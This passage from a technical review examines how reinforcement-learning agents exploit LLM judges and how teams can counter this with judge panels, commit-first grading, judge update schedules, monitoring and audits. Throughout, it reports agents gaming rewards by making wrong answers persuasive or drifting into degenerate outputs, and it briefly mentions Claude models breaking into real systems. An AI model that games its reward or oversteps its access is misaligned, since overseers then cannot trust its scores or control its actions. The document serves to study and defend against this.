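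They also point out that a reward model trained on comparisons can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its predictions. If one ensemble member's constant is low enough, its score will always be the lowest, so the team must put the scores on a common scale before taking the minimum.

The rule for combining judges' scores has mattered less than the choice of judges. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between rules, and the mean performed best or nearly best. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for choosing among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and none chose significantly better answers than the mean of five judges. That mean overstated the chosen answer's quality less than a single judge did. But the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test had little chance of detecting differences between the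 rules.

In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) replaced the ensemble with one reward model that outputs a score and an uncertainty, and subtracted the uncertainty from the reward. In their tests, the scores from an ensemble of five models differed about as much on ordinary chat as on unfamiliar legal questions and foreign-language text, and the ensemble took five times as much compute to run. The single model reported higher uncertainty on the unfamiliar material. Training with its penalized reward delayed the decline in quality and reached a higher peak.

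Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a more varied panel during a long training run on grade-school mathematics. The reward was the average log-probability that four models gave to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. Three were frozen models from different families, and the fourth was the agent itself. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The ceiling of 1 − A from the previous section gave little protection here, because it rose as accuracy fell.

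In the same set-up with the agent as its only judge, showing the judge the true answer for 1% of training prompts largely prevented the collapse. This helped more than adding three extra judges.

### How independent current judges are

Judges from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels for each question. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent judges of the same accuracy. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of this shortfall across four datasets. When all nine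 judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

More accurate judges can be less independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91–93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A panel of six frontier models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for the three frontier models, because the additional judges were much less accurate.

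Both studies used fixed questions. Training rewards the agent for finding errors the judges share, so these figures may overstate the protection a panel gives during training.

When judges share errors, a majority vote can also reject correct answers. Yue and Vance, whose agents learned to refuse questions about the capitals of former states, replaced the single judge with a majority vote of five. The panel rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers, and the two agents tested then refused questions about 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known.

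### Disagreement as an alarm

A team can also leave the reward unchanged and use disagreement only for monitoring. At each checkpoint, several judges score the same outputs, and the team uses a CUSUM to track the average per-output variance of the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same data disagreed more as the agent trained, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. A rise in the average variance can therefore be an early sign of exploitation.

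Disagreement among judges can't reveal an error they all share. If three judges each give a summary 0.8, its true quality might be 0.8, or it might be 0.6 with each judge scoring it 0.2 too high. The scores are identical in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, so a team needs human labels or exact checks to tell the two cases apart.

Disagreement may fall as exploitation succeeds. In the earlier example, the three judges disagree on 45% of bad outputs at the start and on 63% once the agent produces only convincing ones. If the agent improves its tricks until each judge accepts 95%, they disagree on 14%. A team that checked only at the beginning and end would see disagreement fall from 45% to 14%.

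### A unanimous panel against self-play

Zhou tested a panel of three judges (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B) on the wrong answers from the self-play experiment described in the previous section. An answer passed only if all three judges accepted it. The panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before self-play and 55% afterwards. These figures come from the mildest of three runs, and the average across all three after self-play was 65%.

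In the mildest run, Llama alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two judges barely helped. Independent judges with the same individual acceptance rates would still have accepted 47%, so shared errors were only part of the reason. The larger problem was that self-play had raised every judge's acceptance rate, to between 57% and 92%, although the agent had trained only against Qwen's verdicts.

Panels did better on programs that nobody had optimised against a judge. Three judges unanimously accepted 16% of wrong programs, while the strictest judge alone accepted 26%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted only 7%.

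Zhou then used the panel's unanimous verdict as the training reward. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy stayed the same. The agent's wrong answers also became more persuasive to Qwen3-14B, a judge it had not trained against, whose acceptance rate rose from 56% to 85%.

Changing the judge's family didn't solve the problem either. Training the Qwen agent against Llama produced a judge–truth gap of 0.40, compared with about 0.61 for self-judging on the same questions. Zhou cites *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) as evidence that a judge from another family is more reliable than a model judging itself.

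### Why combining approvals preserves a shared weakness

Zhou also proves a general result about such panels. Let s measure how plausible a wrong answer looks. The proof makes three assumptions:

1. Each judge's chance of accepting a wrong answer never falls as s rises.
2. For answers with the same s, the judges' errors are independent.
3. An extra approval never causes the combined rule to reject an answer, and the rule accepts any answer that every judge accepts.

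The panel's chance of accepting a wrong answer then never falls as s rises, and it approaches 1 wherever every judge's chance does. Majority votes, weighted votes and unanimity all satisfy the third assumption. Under any of these rules, an agent that makes its errors more plausible therefore never lowers its chance of passing, and usually raises it.

Panels can still be useful despite the proof. In the earlier example, requiring unanimity cut the acceptance of bad outputs from 40% to 17%. The proof shows only the direction in which that 17% will move.

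The first assumption matters most. It fails for a judge that runs the agent's code or looks up its sources, because such a judge can reject an answer however plausible it looks. Treating plausibility as a single quantity may also be too simple. The acceptances of Zhou's three judges had correlations of 0.29 to 0.38, which is consistent with either one shared signal or several partly shared ones. The second assumption favours the panel, because any further dependence between judges would make unanimous mistakes more common.

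A disagreement penalty can violate the third assumption. With λ = 1, raising one judge's score lowers the reward once that score is more than 0.5 above the mean. But the penalty is zero when all the judges overrate an answer equally, so it doesn't remove the shared weakness.

### Making the judge answer first

A judge can often solve a problem that it grades badly. Zhou's Qwen3-4B judge solved about 93% of the mathematics problems when it worked alone. Zhou tried three changes to the procedure:

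| What the judge does | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Grades the agent's answer | About 90% |
| Gets an instruction to recompute the answer while grading | 71.9% |
| Writes down its own answer, then compares it with the agent's | 1.2% |
| Solves the problem without seeing the agent's answer | 1.0–1.2% |

The two middle rows come from 128 questions. The agent got about 90 of them wrong, so 1.2% is about one answer. The last row is more reliable because it covers the full test of 1,319 questions. The judge also accepted 97% of right answers on that test.

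The judge has to commit to its own answer before using the agent's, and accept only a match. Hiding the agent's answer isn't essential, since it was visible in the third row too. A wrong answer passes only if the judge independently makes the same mistake, so more persuasive writing doesn't help the agent. A judge that solves 93% of the problems can accept at most 7% of wrong answers, and usually far fewer, because two wrong answers seldom match.

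A judge that solved each problem without seeing the agent's answer also worked as a training reward, accepting none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The new reward prevented inflation, but the agent's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

When the experiment was repeated with a Gemma agent, the ordinary Qwen judge accepted more than 60% of wrong answers in the runs with exploitation, while the Qwen judge that solved the problems first accepted 1% or less. Part of that difference may come from extra reasoning, since the judge that solved the problems first could write up to 2,048 tokens and the Gemma agent's own judge only 256.

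Yue and Vance found that even the agent's own earlier answers can serve as the commitment. Before training, they sampled 32 of the agent's answers to each question and took the most common. They then rewarded the agent for matching that answer, or for saying "I don't know" when the samples disagreed. On new questions, it scored on average within 0.2 points (out of 100) of an agent trained with the answer key, and it refused only about a tenth of the questions about former-state capitals. This method can't correct mistakes that the starting agent makes consistently.

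### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Having the judge solve the task first makes the reward depend on the judge's ability to do the task. Zhou tested this in the best-of-16 programming experiment from the previous section. Solving the task first reduced the judge–truth gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

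Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same problem with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Another model wrote programs in batches, and each new batch started from the two highest-scoring programs. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from the judge. One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 and 93 programs received high scores but failed hidden tests because they also merged intervals that didn't touch. The judge had praised the faulty line. When the judge solved the task first, the number of such programs fell to zero in both runs.

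The second task was to parse durations written as text. Having the judge solve it first raised the number of flawed programs with high scores from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution accepted malformed durations. In one run, the final programs passed exactly the same share of hidden tests as the judge's solution.

Gozel recommends having the judge solve a sample of tasks and checking its solutions with hidden tests before relying on this method. The check cost about 15 pence for Claude Opus 4.8, which failed the duration task in all three attempts. It solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so the success on that task may have been partly due to luck in which solution it committed to. The study had only four tasks, and two of them showed no exploitation under either method.

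The method seems rare in practice. Gozel examined 24 default judge configurations from eight evaluation frameworks and found that none used it. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the agent's answer already in view, an instruction similar to the one under which Zhou's judge still accepted 71.9%.

### What open-ended work would require

Two good summaries of the same papers can differ in almost every sentence, so a judge can't simply compare its own summary with the agent's. It needs to commit to something narrower. For example, it could first read the papers and list the ten main findings with their numbers and caveats, then check which ones the agent reported correctly. Zhou suggests committed rubrics and executable tests but leaves them to future work.

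Committing to a rubric in advance isn't enough. In the runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the rubrics existed before the agent wrote anything, yet the agent still exploited the judges. The judge still has discretion when it compares the answer with the rubric, so the 1 − solve-accuracy limit no longer applies. To reduce that discretion, software can compare numbers and dates exactly, and a judge can assess a finding by quoting the sentence that states it and checking each required part separately.

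The list must cover errors as well as omissions. Mahmoud and colleagues found that with the stronger training judge, answers became more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, according to judges that didn't use the rubric. A summary could likewise report all ten findings and add five false ones. The judge would therefore have to check every claim in the summary against the papers, because a claim missing from its list could be false or could be a correct finding that the judge overlooked.

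A team could test the whole procedure by planting known errors in good summaries, such as a changed patient count or a missing caveat, and counting how many the judge misses. It would need to repeat the test with errors from the current agent's work, because planted errors may be easier to spot than errors that training has made persuasive.

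## Slowing the judge with update schedules, averaging and penalties for change

A judge that catches most errors at the start of a run may miss many later, because the agent begins to produce kinds of output that nobody tested the judge on. Freezing the judge keeps its standard constant but leaves it poorly prepared for these new outputs. Retraining it on them can help, but each retraining changes the reward, and the judge can drift along with the agent. Several methods compromise by letting the judge change only slowly or within limits.

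### How a frozen judge goes stale

A judge can become less useful during training without making gross mistakes. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) points out that an agent's outputs for the same prompt become closer in quality as the agent improves, so the judge must detect finer differences. A criterion such as clarity may separate good summaries from bad ones early in training, but it stops doing so once every summary is clear. Under GRPO, the agent then learns nothing if the scores are tied, or learns from random errors that break the tie.

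The paper's judge reads each group of outputs and writes a new rubric for it, and a frozen model then checks every output against that rubric. The researchers trained this judge on outputs from the original agent and used it to train the agent. They then trained the judge again, either on more outputs from the original agent or on outputs from the improved one. Training on the improved agent's outputs increased accuracy more, while further training on the original agent's outputs could make the judge worse.

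They also continued training the improved agent, once with the updated judge and once with the previous one. The updated judge produced larger gains on all four open-ended benchmarks. This second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staleness, because the updated judge had also received more training.

### What a judge gains and loses when it learns from new labels

Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, fitted a judge to known rewards in WebShop, a simulated online shop that rewards purchases according to how much of the customer's request they satisfy. Over 20 rounds, a code-writing model revised the judge's program to predict the rewards for clothing purchases. The researchers then froze the judge and compared it with a fixed-rubric judge on other products. Each cell below gives results for two shopping agents, one developed with the fitted judge and one with the fixed rubric.

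| True outcome | Number of cases | Fixed rubric's average error | Fitted judge's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete failure | 15 / 22 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.40 / 0.30 |
| Partly completed | 287 / 297 | 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.19 / 0.18 |
| Complete success | 198 / 181 | 0.34 / 0.24 | 0.15 / 0.14 |

On partly completed tasks, the fitted judge's error was 23% and 25% lower. On complete failures it was at least twice as high, because the fitted judge gave worthless purchases an average score of 0.30 to 0.40. There were few such cases, but they matter because an agent can learn to exploit undeserved rewards. Even so, when the starting agent was undeveloped, the fitted judge led to a true reward of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for the fixed rubric.

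Neither judge changed while the agents developed, so *JET* shows the effect of fitting a judge to labels once. In *VERA*, Xu, Mohd Razak and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrained a judge that decides whether cases in a company's auditing task are critical. They trained it first on about 65,000 human-checked cases and then on four batches of newer ones. They tested it on 2,634 older cases to measure retention and on 894 later cases to measure forward performance. The table shows the share of critical cases that an 8-billion-parameter judge caught.

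| Training after the initial 65,000 cases | Older cases | Later cases |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 85.8% | 65.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on each batch | 72.5% | 57.6% |
| VERA, without old cases in the mix | 78.7% | 61.6% |
| VERA, with randomly chosen old cases | 85.0% | 69.7% |
| VERA, with old cases it selected | 86.0% | 72.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the judge miss more critical cases in both sets. It flagged fewer cases, but its flags were more often right, and the published scores imply that the share of correct flags on the later cases rose from 53% to 72%. Adding old cases to the training data prevented most of the additional misses, even when the researchers chose those cases at random. VERA's selection method did slightly better, but the percentages imply that the later set contained only 99 critical cases, so its three-point advantage amounts to three cases in a single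 training run.

A judge's average accuracy can also improve while its accuracy in one area drops sharply. When Xu and colleagues retrained a judge on public feedback from Chatbot Arena, it beat the baselines on four other benchmarks, but its accuracy on safety questions fell from 81% to 50%. This happened even though the training mix included old cases and the loss function penalised change. Another 24 training steps on questions randomly selected from the same safety benchmark's wider pool restored accuracy to 81% on separate questions. A team could make this repair only if its anchor set revealed the drop. Xu and colleagues did not train an agent against any of these judges.

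### Updating the judge every K steps

The simplest brake is to keep the judge frozen for K agent steps, then replace it with a retrained version. If Jₙ is the judge after n retrainings, the training judge at step t is:

Sₜ = Jₙ, where n is t/K rounded down

Between updates, any new drift comes from the agent exploiting the judge. At each update, the team can compare the old and new judges on the same outputs and reject the new one before the agent trains against it.

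Updating the judge only every K steps limits how often it changes, but not how far it moves each time. With K at 10, the judge changes 100 times in 1,000 steps. If each retraining continues until the judge fits the latest data, those 100 updates could move it as far as 1,000 smaller ones. The team therefore also needs to limit the learning rate or the number of training steps per update.

A large K gives the agent more time to exploit the same flaws. In the six CHERRL runs described earlier, exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, so a first update at step 500 would have come too late in all of them.

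### A toy with 4,096 possible outputs

*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) compares update schedules in a system small enough to measure exactly. Every output is a sequence of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so there are 4,096 possible outputs, each with a fixed true quality. The agent and judge are small neural networks, and the judge starts out partly accurate. Sarr could list every output, so the measurements of the agent's average quality and the judge's rank correlation with true quality had no sampling error.

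| Judge | Final true quality | Final rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Updated after every agent update | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Updated once per 10 agent updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| The same, with a small labelled correction | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Average of several judges | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Reset periodically to the starting judge | 1.77 | 0.72 |

With continual updates, true quality rose in the first round and barely rose after that, while the judge's scores kept climbing. By the third round, the agent produced nearly the same output every time. Slower updates kept its outputs varied for longer. The labelled correction used the true quality of a random 5% sample of outputs. When Sarr corrected the judge continuously with the true quality, the agent reached 2.21, so it was capable of more than the 1.59 at which it had plateaued.

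The frozen judge had a higher rank correlation than the slowly updated one, yet its agent did worse. Accuracy across all 4,096 outputs may therefore matter less than accuracy on the outputs the agent is choosing between. Sarr argues that slow updates give the agent more time to explore before the judge drifts. This doesn't fully explain the results, because the frozen judge also preserved more variety than continual updates did, yet quality barely improved.

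The comparison is also biased toward the slow schedules. Sarr tried updates every 2, 5 and 10 agent steps and reported the best result, and made a similar choice for the combined method. One of the five runs with continual updates got stuck at a much lower quality, which lowered the average for continual updates. Averaging several judges raised the mean to 1.75 mainly by avoiding such a run, without improving the best runs. About half of the slow schedule's advantage over continual updates could also come from avoiding a stuck run.

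The toy experiment has no language or prompts and only one size of output space. Apart from the labelled correction, its judge learned without true labels, unlike a judge that a team retrains on human ratings. The experiment shows that an intermediate update speed can beat both extremes, but it doesn't establish the right K for a language model.

### A moving average of the judge's weights

A team can retrain one copy of the judge freely and use a smoothed copy as the training judge. The usual smoothing method is an exponential moving average, which updates each weight as follows:

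averaged weightₙ = d × averaged weightₙ₋₁ + (1 − d) × latest weightₙ

The decay d is between 0 and 1. At 0.99, each update moves the averaged weight 1% of the way towards the latest one.

Suppose the latest weight rises by v at every update, and let L be its lead over the averaged weight. At the next update, the lead grows to L + v, and the average then closes 1% of that gap, leaving a lead of 0.99 × (L + v). The lead stops growing when L = 0.99 × (L + v), which gives L = 99v, so the averaged judge is 99 updates behind the latest one. From then on, the averaged weight also rises by v at every update, because 1% of 100v is v.

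If small changes in the weights change the scores proportionally, the same arithmetic applies to bias. Suppose each update adds 0.0002 to the latest judge's bias:

| Updates | Bias added to the latest judge | Bias added to the averaged judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| 500 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| 1,000 | 0.200 | 0.180 |

Averaging removes most of the drift over the first 100 updates but only a tenth of it over 1,000, so it delays drift without bounding it. The delay can still give people time to notice a problem, especially if the team also updates the judge less often. With one judge update per 10 agent steps, a lag of 99 updates lasts 990 agent steps.

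Averaging works much better against temporary errors. If each retraining added an independent random error to the weights, a decay of 0.99 would reduce the standard deviation of those errors by a factor of 14. But averaging also delays repairs. After the team corrects a flaw in the latest judge, the averaged judge takes 69 updates to get halfway to the correction.

Some indirect evidence comes from image generation. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an image model to render legible text, with a text-recognition program supplying the reward. Their method compares the current model with a moving average of its past versions. When the average followed the model quickly, training progressed faster, but the model's KL divergence from its starting point became large and unstable. Its images degenerated into plain text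 on flat backgrounds, which still earned high rewards. The moving average was of the model being trained, so the experiment doesn't show how well an averaged judge would work.

### Averaging separately trained judges

A team can also average the weights of several judges:

averaged weights = (weights₁ + weights₂ + … + weightsₘ) / m

Ramé and colleagues introduced this method as WARM in 2024. Wolf and colleagues explain that because the average is a single judge, training doesn't require running every member of an ensemble.

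Wolf and colleagues tested averaging in their four-round experiment. In each round, they trained a new judge on the gold model's comparisons of the current agent's answers to 1,000 instructions, then trained the agent against the latest judge alone, a judge made by averaging all the judges' weights, or the average of all the judges' scores. With judges of 70 million parameters, the three methods performed about equally well. With judges of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score helped much more.

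Earlier research found that averaged weights outperformed ensembles. Wolf and colleagues suggest that their result differed because their judges came from different rounds and had learned from quite different outputs.

Giving every past judge equal weight slows drift more than a moving average does. If each new judge moves by the same amount, the average of all of them moves at half that speed. This still doesn't bound the drift, and because the average falls further behind the newest judge every round, it becomes less suited to the agent's current outputs.

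### Penalties for moving away from an earlier judge

A penalty discourages the judge from changing its scores unless the new labels give it good reason to. A simple version is:

loss = average of [Sₙ(y) − label(y)]² + λ × average of [Sₙ(y) − S_ref(y)]²

Here S_ref is an earlier judge and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the judge could choose each score independently, the best score for an output would be:

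Sₙ = (label + λ × S_ref) / (1 + λ)

Much depends on whether S_ref is the previous judge or the starting one. Suppose the starting judge gives an output 0.60, the new labels say 0.90, and λ is 4:

| Retrainings | Penalty towards the previous judge | Penalty towards the starting judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.66 |

When the penalty pulls the judge towards its previous version, each retraining closes a fifth of the remaining distance. This is a moving average of scores with a decay of 0.8, so it too only delays drift. When the penalty pulls towards the starting judge, the score stays at 0.66 however many times the team retrains, and even a label of 1 could raise it only to 0.68. Real judges can't set each score independently, so their limit would be less exact.

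Limiting how much the judge can change also limits how much it can improve. If the output deserves 0.90, the judge with the fixed reference will keep underrating it by 0.24. The penalty also does nothing to stop the agent from exploiting flaws in the starting judge.

VERA penalizes the KL divergence between the current and previous judges' verdict probabilities. The penalty's coefficient is 0.02 for most cases and 0.002 for new cases that the previous judge got wrong, so the judge can change more easily where the labels show that it should. Xu and colleagues did not test the method without this penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

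The team must also decide which outputs to apply the penalty to. Applying it to old outputs helps preserve what the judge learned earlier, while leaving it freer to learn about new outputs. Applying it to the agent's current outputs limits changes to the judge more directly, but can preserve the high scores that an earlier version of the judge gave to exploitative outputs.

The same choice arises for the KL penalty on the agent, whose reference can stay fixed or be updated. Zhu and colleagues note that the best policy under such a penalty multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the penalty's strength, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If one output's reward exceeds another's by β, the ratio of their probabilities rises by a factor of about 2.7. With a fixed reference, that factor stays the same however long training continues. If each round's policy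 becomes the next round's reference, the factors multiply, reaching about 22,000 after ten rounds. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the original model. A stronger penalty generally gave better-looking images but slowed training.

### Keeping old labels in the training mix

Old labelled data can slow the judge without an explicit penalty, because the judge must continue to score familiar outputs correctly while it learns about new ones. If old items have weight w, the loss is:

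loss = (total error on new items + w × total error on old items) / (number of new items + w × number of old items)

VERA sets w to 0.15, so each old case counts about a seventh as much as a new one. By the end, its 8-billion-parameter auditing judge was using only 747 old cases.

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using labels from earlier rounds. Training each judge on all the labels so far gave the highest gold scores, especially when the agent had moved 50–200 nats from its starting point. Training on a mixture of old and new labels no larger than a single round's data did slightly better than using only the latest labels. Much of the benefit of using all the labels therefore probably came from having up to four times as many, not from including older ones.

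Pooling also slows adaptation. If each round adds the same number of labels, the newest labels make up a quarter of the pool in round four and a tenth in round ten. The team can give the newest labels more weight, but this risks the forgetting that Xu and colleagues observed.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* uses a fixed dataset with seven ranked responses to each prompt. Part of the judge's training reward comes from writing criteria that divide the current agent's outputs. If a share v of the outputs meets a criterion, the criterion earns v(1 − v), which is highest when half of them do. But this reward doesn't depend on which outputs are better, so swapping every "yes" and "no" would reverse the judge's preferences without changing the reward.

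The ranked data supply the missing direction. The judge writes criteria after seeing the current outputs, and the frozen model applies the same criteria to the ranked responses. If Sᵢ is the score of the response ranked i, the judge also receives:

Σ log σ(Sᵢ − Sⱼ) / [(j − i) × 2^(i−1)], summed over all pairs with i < j

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The pair made up of the best and second-best responses contributes −0.47 if the best leads by 0.5 and −0.97 if it trails by 0.5. The denominator gives more weight to responses near the top of the ranking and to pairs with similar ranks.

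The judge's accuracy averaged 58.1% across six benchmarks with both parts of the reward, 56.9% without the ranked data, and 52.7% without the reward for dividing current outputs. The ranked data added little, but the test covered only one stage of training on one agent's outputs, and any benefit from preventing drift might appear only after many updates. Because the ranked data train the judge, they can't also serve as its anchor set.

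### When a better judge comes too late

In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, retraining narrowed the gap between the judge's scores and the gold scores. In the first round, agents that moved more than about 200 nats from the start fell to negative gold scores. By the fourth round, agents that had restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores at similar distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some exploitation remained after four.

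These gains depended on restarting the agent from the original model in every round. When the agent continued from its previous weights, it exploited the judge again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. With the same mixture of old and new labels, restarted agents improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the continuing agent's outputs, which left little for a better judge to reinforce.

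They also tried starting each round from a blend of the agent's weights from before and after the previous round. This produced steady gains on average and worked better with the larger judges, but it didn't fix the runs with the worst exploitation. The agent had only 410 million parameters, and larger agents might recover more easily. The gold model was also the only measure of quality.

A restart discards everything the agent has learned, including real improvements. A team can reduce that loss by saving the agent's weights regularly and, after repairing the judge, resuming from the last version saved before exploitation began.

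## Spacing the checkpoints, responding to an alarm, and the cost

How much training a restart discards depends on how long exploitation continued before the team responded. Suppose the judge–truth gap widens by r per step, audit checkpoints are I steps apart, and the team responds D steps after the first checkpoint that follows the start of exploitation. By then, the gap has widened by at most:

r × (I + D)

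On average, exploitation starts halfway between two checkpoints, which replaces I with I/2.

### How far apart to place the checkpoints

Controlled experiments give a rough idea of r. In almost all the runs where Wang and colleagues observed exploitation, the rewarded feature became at least 40% more common within 100 steps of the onset. If that means percentage points, their bonus of 0.5 widened the gap by about 0.20, or 0.002 per step. In the one exception, which rewarded a particular format, the feature took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, so the gap widened by roughly 0.0004 per step.

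Suppose checkpoints are 50 steps apart and labelling takes as long as 25 training steps. The faster exploit could widen the gap by 0.15 before the team responds, and the slower one by 0.03. With checkpoints 100 steps apart, the figures are 0.25 and 0.05. The total undeserved reward grows with the square of the time before the team responds, because the gap keeps widening, so halving that time cuts the total by three quarters.

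If a sequential test needs several checkpoints to raise an alarm, D also grows with the interval, which favours small, frequent samples. With the CUSUM settings described earlier, reviewing 25 outputs every 25 steps detects a shift of 0.05 in about 200 steps. Reviewing 100 outputs every 100 steps requires the same total number of reviews but takes just over 300 steps to detect the shift. The smaller samples cause four times as many false alarms per step, but still only about one every 8,500 steps.

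### Fixed, KL-based and triggered schedules

Checking at a fixed interval, such as the 20 steps between the two-judge comparisons of Yang and colleagues, makes the cost predictable and sets a known limit on how long exploitation can continue before the next check. Lengthening the interval as the run goes on is riskier. Kleinkop and colleagues recalibrated a judge after 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417 scored items, and the next point on that schedule would be 645. If those were training steps, exploitation that began at step 478, as it did in one of Wang's runs, would continue for 167 steps before the next check.

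A team could instead audit whenever the agent has moved a certain distance, measured by KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended on the square root of the KL divergence, which suggests spacing audits evenly in that square root, at 1, 4, 9 and 16 nats. They did not test audit schedules, and an agent's behavior can change a lot over a small KL divergence. An agent that goes from using one trick in 2% of its outputs to using it in 42%, and changes nothing else, moves only about 1 nat. A hosted judge can also change while the agent barely moves. A KL-based schedule therefore needs a maximum number of training steps between audits.

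Signals that take little compute to measure can trigger extra audits. Examples are a sudden increase in output length and a widening gap between the training judge and a reference judge. When Anthropic investigated incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, it used a filter that took little compute to search about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, or about 2%, and found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. An earlier, narrower search had missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. Triggered audits should therefore supplement a fixed schedule rather than replace it.

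### What to do after an alarm

The team should agree on its response before the run starts. The order is the same for both sources of drift, but the actions differ:

| Step | If the judge changed | If the agent exploited the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop training on the new scores | Stop reinforcing the trick |
| Confirm | Score stored outputs with the old and new judges | Have people label fresh, random outputs |
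| Return to an earlier agent | Only if the new scores taught it something harmful | Use the last version from before the onset |
| Repair or refresh | Restore the old judge, or check the new one against human labels | Fix the flawed task, criterion or judge |
| Re-baseline | Measure the anchor gap again | Measure the gap on the restored agent's outputs |

Confirming an alarm requires fresh labels because chance errors in the original labels may have helped trigger it, and those labels would then exaggerate the gap. The auditors in *Avalon-M1*, who examined 10,000 to 100,000 sessions per round, likewise checked every finding against the raw logs before acting on it.

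To choose which agent to restore, the team must find out when exploitation began. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends logging every output in full, with each component of its reward, so that a team can answer new questions about an old run without more computing. The team can then use binary search, checking a version from the middle of the run, then one from the middle of whichever half contains the onset, and so on. With 20 saved versions, this takes at most five checks. A version from just before the alarm may not be early enough, since Wolf and colleagues' agents recovered poorly once exploitation had become established.

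Repairs should address the cause, such as an incorrect reward signal or a vulnerability in the training environment, two examples from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Anthropic doesn't train models directly against its monitors. When a monitor reveals a problem, the company builds a simple test that reproduces it, uses the test to compare fixes, and trains on data separate from both the monitoring data and the test. The monitors can then still provide evidence about whether the fix worked.

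*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a more direct approach. An AI grader looks for exploitation in each group of outputs, and training sets the reward of confirmed cases to zero before computing the advantages. In the first section's example, the advantage of an exploitative summary that scored 0.90 among seven scores of 0.60 would fall from +2.5 to −2.5. Confirmed exploitation stayed below 2% throughout training. But exploits that the grader misses keep their rewards, so training may favour them, and the 2% figure excludes them.

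After the repair, the team restarts its sequential tests from the new baseline. Otherwise, the difference between the old and new judges may set off another alarm.

### When recalibrating the judge pays off

Kleinkop and colleagues compared scheduled recalibration with recalibration triggered by errors. Their judges rated 500 turns of e-commerce chatbot conversations from 1 to 5, and the distribution of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. The triggered version rewrote the judge's prompt whenever the judge's average error over the last 20 or 50 turns reached a threshold of 0.4 or 0.6.

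Seven of the eight triggered settings matched or beat the schedule. The most responsive, with 20 turns and a threshold of 0.4, reduced the average error from 0.59 to 0.49 with one rewriting method and from 0.53 to 0.47 with another. It also recalibrated more often, which may explain some of its advantage. All the settings used an immediate and perfect human score for every turn, which would be impractical for a training team.

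Recalibration can also backfire. One method that rewrote the rubric had an error 54% lower than the original prompt's just before the shift and 8% higher just after it. Its error was still 4% higher after the next scheduled recalibration, but 32% lower by the end of the stream. A team should therefore keep the original judge available and compare it with each new version on recent labels. In training, each recalibration also changes the reward, which is a reason to recalibrate less readily than in these experiments.

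### Weekly audits at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* describes regular audits in a working system. At Netflix, language models write short explanations of why a viewer might like a title, and judges decide whether the service can show each explanation. Netflix doesn't use the judges to train these models, but the judges can lose accuracy as the catalogue changes.

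Each week, people rate about 300 explanations. The sample includes some that passed immediately, some that passed after revision and some that the judges rejected, with extra weight on new titles. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority label counts as the truth. The system then scores the judge and each rater against that label, and raises an alert if:

judge's score < raters' average − 2 × raters' standard deviation

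Suppose three raters correctly reject 86%, 90% and 94% of the bad explanations. The judge must reject at least 82%, which is two standard deviations below the raters' mean. If the raters' figures are 75%, 85% and 95%, the minimum falls to 65%. Setting the minimum this way avoids failing the judge because a sample is difficult, but it makes the test much weaker when raters disagree. A standard deviation from three people is also very uncertain, so the minimum could vary widely from week to week.

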